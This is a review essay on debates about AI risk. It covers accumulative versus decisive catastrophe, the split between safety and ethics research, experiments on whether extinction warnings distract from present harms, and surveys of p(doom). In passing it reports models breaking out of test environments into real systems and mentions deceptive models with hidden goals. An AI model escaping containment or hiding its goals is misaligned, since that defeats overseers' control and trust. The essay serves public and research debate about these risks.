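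Electric generators did not help design better generators, whereas AI may now be helping to design better AI, though how much is disputed. In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in an essay listed in AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance* that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, citing early evidence from two case studies. The AI Futures Project's estimate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress doesn't contradict this, because AI can speed up research a good deal without doing the open-ended part. But Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with earlier technologies gets weaker as the speedup grows.

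Results in mathematics also weaken the comparison. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #189*, OpenAI published solutions in October 2026 to 90 of the top 500 open problems, after an average of three hours of high-end computing on each. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that they would expect sudden progress in this kind of work because a proof, unlike work in medicine or law, is easy to check and harms nobody if it is wrong. That defends their economic forecast well, since the forecast is about how fast people change the way they work. It supports their view of safety less, because hacking and AI research also happen inside computers, where a system can easily retry and quickly find out whether it has succeeded.

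Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea of superintelligence because, they argue, nobody can place minds on a single scale of intelligence. The AI Futures Project answers with a joke paper that uses the same reasoning to show that no machine can ever be larger than a human. A snake can be longer than a person and much thinner, so size has no single scale either, yet everyone knows that a jumbo jet is larger than a person. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a simpler answer to a similar objection from Pinker. He writes that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, and that at some point a successor will pass humans. Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument, that AI should be compared with people who use AI. They admit that in chess a human partner now adds almost nothing, but predict that few important tasks will turn out like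 chess. Much of the disagreement depends on whether they are right.

A reader can reject their view of AI as a mere tool and still accept their policy. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, calls that view deeply wrong but allows that their conclusions may be correct. If AI is abnormal, it is even more important not to slow defences while adversaries speed up their attacks.

### How smaller harms could add up

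The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. A *decisive* risk is an open takeover, such as a superintelligence that escapes control. An *accumulative* risk is "a gradual accumulation of critical AI-induced threats" that weakens economic and political institutions until they can't cope with a shock. Most of the 2015 survey's arguments about a hard takeoff concern decisive risk.

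*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) had already described many of the connections. A *risk factor* may not cause an existential catastrophe by itself, but it makes one more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which need not destroy humanity but might push governments to use or develop weapons that could. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI systems already in use, or soon to be, are also risk factors. They do not deny the danger from AGI, but the causal chains they describe do not depend on it.

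Here is one such chain, made up for illustration from links that they and Narayanan and Kapoor describe:

1. Two powerful countries each fear that the other will win a race in AI. They cut corners on safety, put money into autonomous weapons and stop cooperating on other dangers.
2. Chatbots answer questions that used to send readers to news sites. Newspapers lose income, and fewer reporters check what governments and companies say.
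3. Cheap surveillance gives governments more power over their citizens, who find it harder to object to the race.
4. An unexplained cyberattack cuts off a city's electricity. Each government blames the other, the public has no source it trusts, and officials who might once have telephoned their counterparts no longer know them.
5. The crisis turns into a war between nuclear powers.

No AI in this story has goals of its own, and no single step before the last looks like a catastrophe. Small changes can still matter because their effects multiply. Suppose a crisis leads to war only if reliable news, diplomacy and human control of weapons all fail, and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, one crisis in 1,000 ends in war. If AI triples each safeguard's chance of failure to three in ten, war becomes 27 times as likely, at 27 crises in 1,000. The numbers are invented, and real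 safeguards would probably tend to fail together, which would make war more likely still.

The remedies for accumulative risk differ from those for decisive risk. Aligning a superintelligence would not prevent the chain, because no single superintelligence causes it. But people can break the chain at any link, for instance by supporting newspapers or keeping a diplomatic channel open, and these steps are worth taking for other reasons too. Narayanan and Kapoor adopt much of Kasirzadeh's distinction, with two reservations. Her account relies heavily on hostile people such as cyberattackers, while they worry about companies' ordinary pursuit of profit. They also think accumulated harm would be extremely serious but probably not existential. In their October essay they add that people ignore the risk of a pandemic because pandemics are rare, and ignore slow decay because they get used to it.

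The idea of accumulative risk is easy to stretch, because almost any social problem can be included in a chain of events that ends in disaster. A long chain is less likely than a short one, though a great many long chains could together pose a larger risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also deliberately leave out the benefits of AI, which might help governments detect an epidemic or trace an attack. Their paper therefore shows that these routes to catastrophe exist, but does not try to show that AI has raised the total risk. Still, anyone who takes the gradual route in the 2015 survey seriously has reason to take accumulative risk seriously too, since it assumes less about machines' goals.

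### Whether safety and ethics should be one field

If today's harms can contribute to a catastrophe, it is odd for separate groups to study the two. *What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Jacqueline Harding of Stanford and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini of Rutgers, defends a broad definition that would bring these groups together by counting any research meant to reduce harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that some safety researchers instead treat the field as concerned with catastrophes from future systems, and others as a branch of safety engineering.

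Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have, whatever people mean by it now. They think this matters because a field's boundaries influence what its members read, whom they work with, who gets funding and whom politicians consult. The broad definition also brings out connections that the narrow one hides. Developers filter hateful material and instructions for weapons out of training data in much the same way. Researchers who look inside a model to check for deception can use similar tools to check for discrimination, since a decision can look fair from outside and still depend on race. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want funders and governments to judge each project by how much harm it could prevent, and want people who study social harms to take part in political discussions of AI safety.

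Kasirzadeh wants a broader field for more practical reasons. She and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two thirds proposed or tested a specific way to reduce some risk. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025), she argues that politicians should treat AI as they have treated earlier technologies such as aviation, nuclear power and medicines. They could then write laws about failures that inspectors can observe, without first deciding whether superintelligence is possible. She would still consider unlikely catastrophes but give more prominence to risks that people can already measure. Her model is safety engineering, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider too narrow a basis for the field. Engineers are good at finding faults, but a surveillance system can do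 harm even when it works perfectly.

The co-authorship study by Roytburg and Miller, published in December 2025, is the best measurement of the present division between safety and ethics research. They started with 102,329 conference papers and a list of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. Of the papers they kept, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms and 609 used both. They linked co-authors, excluding anyone with only one paper, and calculated the share of links between people in the same field.

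Overall, 83.1% of links join researchers in the same field. This is higher than the share for either safety researchers (73.5%) or ethics researchers (68.2%) because a link between the fields counts once in the overall figure but lowers the share for both fields. Out of 1,000 links, about 469 would join two safety researchers, 362 would join two ethics researchers and 169 would join one of each. If people had chosen partners without regard to field, about half the links would have been between fields. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels and rewired the network at random 1,000 times, and found that chance could not plausibly explain the separation. When they removed the 400 best-connected researchers, the share of links within one field rose to 90.7%, so a fairly small number of people provide much of the connection between the fields.

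The calculation assigned every researcher to one side or the other, though many had written about both subjects, so the measure may overstate how far apart people are. It also doesn't show why they work separately. Researchers trained in machine learning might rarely write with those trained in law or sociology even if they agreed about everything.

Roytburg and Miller propose that AI ethics and AI safety researchers share research programmes and venues, and they name two subjects on which the fields already overlap. Ethics researchers ask for transparency so that people can understand decisions that affect them, and safety researchers work on interpretability. Ethics researchers also ask who is accountable for an AI system, and safety researchers look for ways to supervise systems too capable for one person to check.

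A wider field could easily lose its focus. Silva and Oduro found that few safety papers deal directly with catastrophe even now, and those few could get lost in a field that also covered copyright, privacy and working conditions. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 report for a similar reason. Roytburg and Miller describe engineers' related complaint that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague for anyone to know what to change in a model. Some problems may also need specialists, since methods for finding bias in hiring software were not designed for a system that hides what it is doing.

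Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition leaves room for specialists, as medicine does. It also doesn't settle priorities, because someone who judged every project on its merits might still put most of the money into preventing extinction. Judging projects this way requires a common way to compare a small chance of disaster with a smaller but certain harm, which the two communities don't have. They can still work together on research that serves both, since a reliable test of whether a model's stated reasons are its real reasons would help both a researcher looking for hidden goals and a regulator who suspects that a bank's software is turning people down because they are Black.

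## Does attention to catastrophe reduce attention to present harms?

People who want safety and ethics researchers to work together assume that concern about one kind of harm need not reduce concern about the other, while people who make the distraction argument think it usually does. Both are claims about cause and effect that can be tested, but hardly anyone looked for evidence before 2023. The answer may also differ between public opinion, news coverage, research and law.

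### The argument as a chain of causes

Critics have mostly made the distraction argument in editorials, interviews and blog posts. Swoboda and colleagues rewrote it as a formal argument so that they could check each part. In their version, talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:

1. Hype about AI grows, and so does investment in it.
2. Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy and call for self-regulation.
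3. AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. Political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI.

The other premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

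They find a weak link in each case. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction, and it probably also explains why that fear spread. Executives have a strong voice in AI policy, but tobacco and energy executives had one too, and they usually played risks down. Companies still react to present harms that hurt their brand. In February 2024 Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate images from its Gemini generator "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. That year Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and fake content but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

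Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument that attention to catastrophe distracts from present harms is "largely unsupported", though they allow for some distraction. For example, someone worried about bias might want companies to clean up their training data first, while someone worried about extinction might think this would achieve little.

One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so the evidence deserves a close look. It is real but limited. Much of it comes from 2024, and the veto is now a weaker example because Newsom signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk the following year. Calling the argument unsupported is also a weaker claim than calling it false. The four effects all concern investors, companies and politicians, so the argument as Swoboda and colleagues state it does not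 cover newspapers or researchers' choice of subject.

### Public concern

Part of their case rests on a 2023 check by Grunewald, who works on AI governance and was frustrated that people on both sides kept asserting an answer without looking at data. Grunewald compared Google searches from before and after warnings of extinction multiplied that spring. Searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" had gone up.

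Grunewald then used a simple statistical model to estimate how much interest in existential risk affected interest in other subjects. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by about 0.3 standard deviations. Searches about copyright fell by about 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to tell apart from zero. Grunewald assumed that nothing except general interest in AI drove both kinds of search, and admitted that this was not accurate. Still, given these figures, it is hard to believe that interest in present harms collapsed in 2023.

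Experiments are better at showing cause, because chance decides who reads what. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, describe three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening text, about existential threats from AI. Another read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and the control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi took the headlines from real stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in style or political slant would not affect the answers.

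The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by ideology and gender. Nobody could take part twice.

- **Study 1**, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants.
- **Study 2**, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain.
- **Study 3**, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans.

Study 1 asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that people's answers might combine likelihood and impact, so Study 2 asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 asked all three questions.

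In Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely, whichever headlines they had read. They gave the two kinds of harm about the same score for impact, even though existential harm would mean the end of humanity. They may not have used the scale to compare the size of the harms, so small changes in impact scores are hard to interpret.

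The next table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of those would look significant by luck even if the headlines had no effect, so the last column gives p-values (roughly, the chance of a difference this large arising by luck) corrected for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Corrected p-value |
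|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
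| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, and nine of the ten changes are increases. If anything, people who had just read about extinction also thought AI slightly more capable of immediate harm. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms.

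The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which only just missed the threshold after correction. It deserves more attention than it has had, because one version of the distraction argument predicts it. The *BMJ* article complained that a biased algorithm looks trivial beside human annihilation. If so, people who have just read about annihilation should still think that bias is common and likely, but should rate its impact lower. Study 2 found that pattern, but the larger Study 3 did not. Study 3's results are consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a drop as large as Study 2's is unlikely among Americans. Half of the people in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas people in Study 3 rated them all. Either difference might explain the mismatch, or Study 2's result might be due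 to chance.

The experiments also collected ratings right after a few minutes of reading, so they can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day or what happens to someone who sees such headlines every week for three years. A more basic problem is that participants can rate extinction, bias and job losses all nine out of ten, but they have limited time, votes and money to divide among them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank outcomes and offered them a petition on responsible AI to sign. Those measures come closer to a real choice, but the published conclusion rests on the three ratings.

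*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post on the result, says the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems."

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers work for advocacy and policy groups that want the public to demand stronger AI regulation, including protection against catastrophe. Their survey, run on 20 and 21 October 2025, tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons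 of mass destruction and existential risk. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. Each person answered 15 questions and saw every message about three times.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and came fourth even among people aged 18 to 24. This method always ranks some theme last, however much people care about it. Each theme was also represented by only three messages, and one odd line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. People also reported what they thought would move them, which may differ from what actually does.

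Even so, if warnings of extinction rarely move people to act, they are unlikely to draw many people away from campaigns about present harms. Trippenbach and colleagues advise people who fear catastrophe to campaign about jobs, children and mental health, because the resulting rules, such as safety tests before release and independent audits, could later cover catastrophic risks too. They admit that such a campaign might produce only a superficial measure, like an age limit for chatbots.

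### News coverage

Existential risk makes up a small share of news coverage of the dangers of AI. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language news articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to identify 16,312 that described harm from AI. Of these, 50.6% covered risks to society, such as job losses and election misinformation, 13.0% covered discrimination and bias, and 7.24% covered existential risks. An article could fall into more than one category.

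The language model was not very accurate at sorting the harms, and the researchers could not collect articles behind paywalls, which excluded many leading newspapers. The gap between 50.6% and 7.24% is large enough to remain despite considerable error, but the gap between discrimination and extinction is less certain. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek and colleagues (2026) analysed 208 articles from three of the missing newspapers, *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, published in the year before generative AI took off. They found that these newspapers put current effects ahead of speculation about the future.

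If coverage of extinction crowded out coverage of discrimination, outlets that wrote more about one should write less about the other. Right-leaning outlets worldwide mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of these articles, against 6.8% for left-leaning ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, found that right-leaning American outlets also wrote more about discrimination and toxic content, in 36.1% of articles against 24.9%. But much of that coverage was about chatbots that seemed biased against conservatives, while left-leaning outlets reported on wrongful arrests and mortgage software that discriminated against people of colour. Right-leaning outlets therefore wrote plenty about bias but little about the kinds that most critics have in mind. This difference looks political, and nothing in the figures suggests that stories about extinction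 caused it.

These totals cover almost three years, so monthly counts by subject would be needed to show what happened to other subjects when extinction suddenly became news in May 2023. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) tracks how the shares of 14 themes, from child safety to cyberattacks, change over time. But shares must add up to 100%, so if articles about extinction doubled and nothing else changed, every other theme's share would fall even though its number of articles stayed the same. To show displacement, one would need to find that the number of articles about, say, discrimination fell more than it would have without the warnings.

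The largest burst of attention to extinction so far came in September 2026. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Both companies paused some tests, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for slowing development. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. According to *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026), his posts said that people building AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade, and they reached more than 100 million people overnight.

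Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the post had over 115 million views by the next day. Coxon also told Axios that he had left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising its value. By comparison, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 6.1 million views for a very similar post in May 2024 by Jan Leike, a researcher leaving OpenAI, and about one million in 48 hours for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026.

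Narayanan and Kapoor use the episode as evidence that the media give extinction more prominence than better-grounded dangers. They write that the summer's break-ins led to a few headlines, orders of magnitude fewer than Coxon's resignation. They suggest several reasons. News of hacking appears every day, and these attacks did no known harm to ordinary people. Extinction is visceral, and safety researchers were eager to talk once reporters had a story. Many people were also shocked to learn that executives who thought disaster was quite likely were still racing ahead.

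They are probably right that extinction gets more attention than hacking, but that doesn't show that one takes attention from the other. The break-ins came before Coxon's resignation, so it cannot have taken coverage from them. It may even have brought them more, since Huamani's report on the resignation, which the Associated Press sent to newspapers, also recounted the break-ins. Hacking got too little attention, but safety researchers had been trying to publicise it too, so the episode is weak evidence about whether concern with catastrophe reduces attention to discrimination or surveillance.

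If Lichtenberg's explanation for the size of the reaction is right, anger about a present harm helped spread a warning about a future one. By September many Americans were already angry about data centres, which they blamed for higher electricity bills. In one Reuters/Ipsos poll, 64% said it was not good to build them rapidly, and 77% worried about the cost of electricity. There was no such anger when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and gave his warning.

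Lichtenberg also describes a less flattering possibility, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is no evidence that Coxon was right. It is also weak evidence that people cared for long. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in Gallup polls only about half a percent of Americans name AI, or computer technology in general, as the country's most important problem. Many more say they are worried when asked about AI directly.

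This low figure makes it less likely that catastrophic risk and present harms from AI compete for public attention. When so few people put AI first, a dramatic story about it mostly takes time from other news, such as the economy or a war. Someone who had never thought about AI before Coxon's post had no concern about algorithmic bias for the post to displace. A pollster could question the same people before and after the next such episode to find out whether those new to the subject become interested in other problems with AI or forget about it.

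### Research and money

Researchers face a trade-off, because a student who spends five years on deceptive models cannot spend the same years on biased ones. But Silva and Oduro found that ethics papers grew as fast as the conferences did, so safety's growing share came mostly from other parts of computer science. Their count of papers cannot rule out that ethics would have grown faster if safety had been less attractive.

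Grunewald looked at funding, which is easier to trace. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. Its grants to DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. On 1 November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Grants can take months to arrange, so the August ones may reflect decisions made before the spring's warnings. Still, the grants are evidence that funding for this work did not stop immediately.

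The funders are also largely different people. A donor who gives to AI safety out of fear of extinction might otherwise have given to malaria nets or pandemic preparedness, so a dollar for safety is not necessarily a dollar lost to ethics. Still, total funding for the two fields is very unequal, and the better-funded field can attract students with more jobs and fellowships.

A survey of people who applied for jobs in both AI safety and AI ethics, or who moved from one field to the other, could help show whether safety funding draws people away from ethics, particularly if it asked what they would have done without the safety job. It would be more informative than studying the effects of the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business in November 2022, which suddenly removed a large source of money for AI safety. If that money had been drawing people away from ethics, ethics groups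 should have found hiring easier afterwards, but ChatGPT came out the same month and changed the job market for everyone in AI.

### Law and government

Displacement is most plausible in government, where the early evidence is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of warnings about extinction, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses as well as tests of the most powerful models. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, removing measures against both kinds of harm. Politicians who oppose one sort of AI regulation often oppose the other, so people worried about present harms and people worried about catastrophe have a common opponent.

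Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 was more one-sided. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and the fourth with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers argued that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable, because a climate summit also puts global warming ahead of local air pollution. But officials who attend a summit on extreme risks have less time for other meetings that week. Some British legislators shared the critics' worry. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* mentions a House of Lords report that called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

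American states have since passed several laws aimed at catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. It defines an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage, a threshold far below the ten million deaths in the 2015 survey. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

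Laws against algorithmic discrimination have had a harder time. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law requiring companies that build or use AI for decisions about jobs, housing or loans to take reasonable care not to discriminate, but legislators postponed it the next year, before it took effect. The companies that objected to it complained about cost and complexity, and would have done so if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. Its delay therefore doesn't show that attention to catastrophe displaced work on discrimination. SB 53 also applies to only a handful of very large AI developers, while a discrimination law like Colorado's reaches thousands of employers, landlords and lenders, who have much more support in a state legislature. Illinois has passed both kinds of law, starting with a 2024 amendment to its Human Rights Act that bars employers from discriminating through AI.

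The clearest case of an official body dropping one subject for another is Britain's. When the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse. This is displacement, but extinction did not replace bias, and fraud and child abuse are present harms. When the *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias, a United Nations panel took it up. The remaining question is whether anyone else in the British government took over the institute's work on bias, because a subject that moves to another office does not necessarily lose attention.

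Coxon's resignation prompted a rush of new proposals. Within about 48 hours, Lichtenberg reports, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, an independent, was preparing a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of parliament proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. All of these responses concerned the most extreme dangers, and a legislature that took them up would have to take time from other work.

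Legislative records could show where that time comes from. One could compare states that debated a law on catastrophic risk with similar states that did not, and count how many bills on discrimination, surveillance or children's safety got a committee hearing in each, before and after the debate. If those bills stalled more often in the states that debated catastrophic risk, and their sponsors said they had run out of time or allies, that would support the critics. The records are public, and the new laws are recent enough that the people who negotiated them can still explain what they gave up to pass them.

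## Can the risk be estimated well enough to act on?

Legislators who give up other bills to pass a law on catastrophic risk need some idea of how large the risk is. People who work on AI often express it as their *p(doom)*, the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe. The term began as shorthand on Less Wrong and spread in 2023, when well-known researchers started telling reporters their figures. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has put his below 0.01%, while Roman Yampolskiy, co-author of the 2015 survey, has put his above 99%.

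### Why the figures differ so much

Some of the spread in estimates comes from people answering different questions. In 2023 Paul Christiano put the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, but the chance of extinction at about 20%. A reporter could call either number his p(doom). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Safety Institute, also says about 50%, but his figure assumes that someone builds superintelligence. Evan Hubinger's "greater than 10%" covers only extinction within the next decade. Geoffrey Hinton has given two figures for the same event, more than 50% on his own assessment and 10% to 20% after allowing for the views of people who disagree with him.

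People who agree on the event can still end up far apart, because a p(doom) usually combines several judgements. The figures in this example are invented:

| Step | Worried person | Sceptical person |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AI far more capable than people this century | 90% | 50% |
| It has goals its makers did not intend | 60% | 20% |
| People fail to notice and correct this in time | 60% | 15% |
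| It goes on to cause an existential catastrophe | 60% | 8% |
| All four happen | 19% | 0.12% |

Neither person holds an outlandish view about any one step, yet one total is about 160 times the other. The method also tends to give low estimates, because every extra step lowers the total and any route to disaster that the person leaves out, such as misuse or the slow erosion of institutions, counts as zero.

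Mark Fisher and John Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, think much of the disagreement is not technical. Their *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) examines whether AGI will transform society, which people have to settle before they can ask whether it will do harm. They found experts divided over whether intelligence needs biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and whether technological progress will continue on its present course. Knowing how today's AI works does not answer any of these questions. They also cite Hinton, who has said that optimists and pessimists differ in mood more than in technical opinion, and that he is "mildly depressed".

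Another possible explanation is that sceptics have never encountered the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this with a questionnaire sent to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. About 10% (111 people) replied. Of these, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the safety researchers' term for Omohundro's point that resources and survival help with almost any goal. Respondents who knew little about such ideas were the least worried. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement.

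The evidence that learning about AI safety makes people more worried is thin. People who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject. The safety researchers in the sample, about ten people at most, were both well informed and worried, and they came mainly from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the study.

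Field also gave each participant a short text to read. Three of the four texts warned about advanced technology, including extracts from Stuart Russell and from Bill Joy's *Wired* article, and the fourth was an ordinary news story. The reading hardly changed participants' opinions. This result fits Fisher and Severini's explanation better than Field's, although a few minutes' reading can do little to correct ignorance. The two sides also overlapped more than the online debate suggests. While 43% thought catastrophic risks "generally overstated", 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least about a fifth must have believed both.

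### What surveys and tournaments have found

The early polls are now mostly of historical interest. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a brief questionnaire they gave to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after machines reached a high level of general ability.

Since then, the main surveys of AI researchers have been the four run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading venues. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026),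 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures.

The newest round dates from December 2024, though AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the details. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 researchers and got 2,052 replies (10%), of which it kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the extinction question doubled to 10%, but the mean rose only to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of respondents change their minds.

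Across all versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, so the field agrees very little about the risk.

The low response rate could heavily bias the result. Of the nearly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited, about 760 gave a figure of 10% or more. If most of those who ignored the email think the subject is silly, the true median is much lower. The sample also probably has too few researchers from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to, and nobody knows whether that raises or lowers the result. Self-selection can have a large effect. Before a public talk on existential risk at Harvard, the people who had chosen to attend put the chance at around 50%.

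A researcher who puts the risk at 10% may still worry more about other things. In the same survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about the spread of false information through AI, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. In late 2024, 34% of respondents preferred faster progress and 34% preferred slower. Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though AI Impacts asked a different question.

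Forecasting tournaments are meant to improve on polls by having participants explain their reasoning and argue with each other. They often include "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting the near future. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants according to the Longterm Wiki, participants estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median estimate was 12% among AI experts and about 2% among superforecasters.

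Each group has a weakness. Some 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody has shown that their skill extends to questions about 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

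The Forecasting Research Institute's latest figures, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, come from a standing panel that it questioned between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute used the same threshold as in the 2022 tournament but asked about two possible worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's summary does not give the number of experts who answered.

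| Survey or forecast | Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,489 AI researchers, over all versions | The same | 10% |
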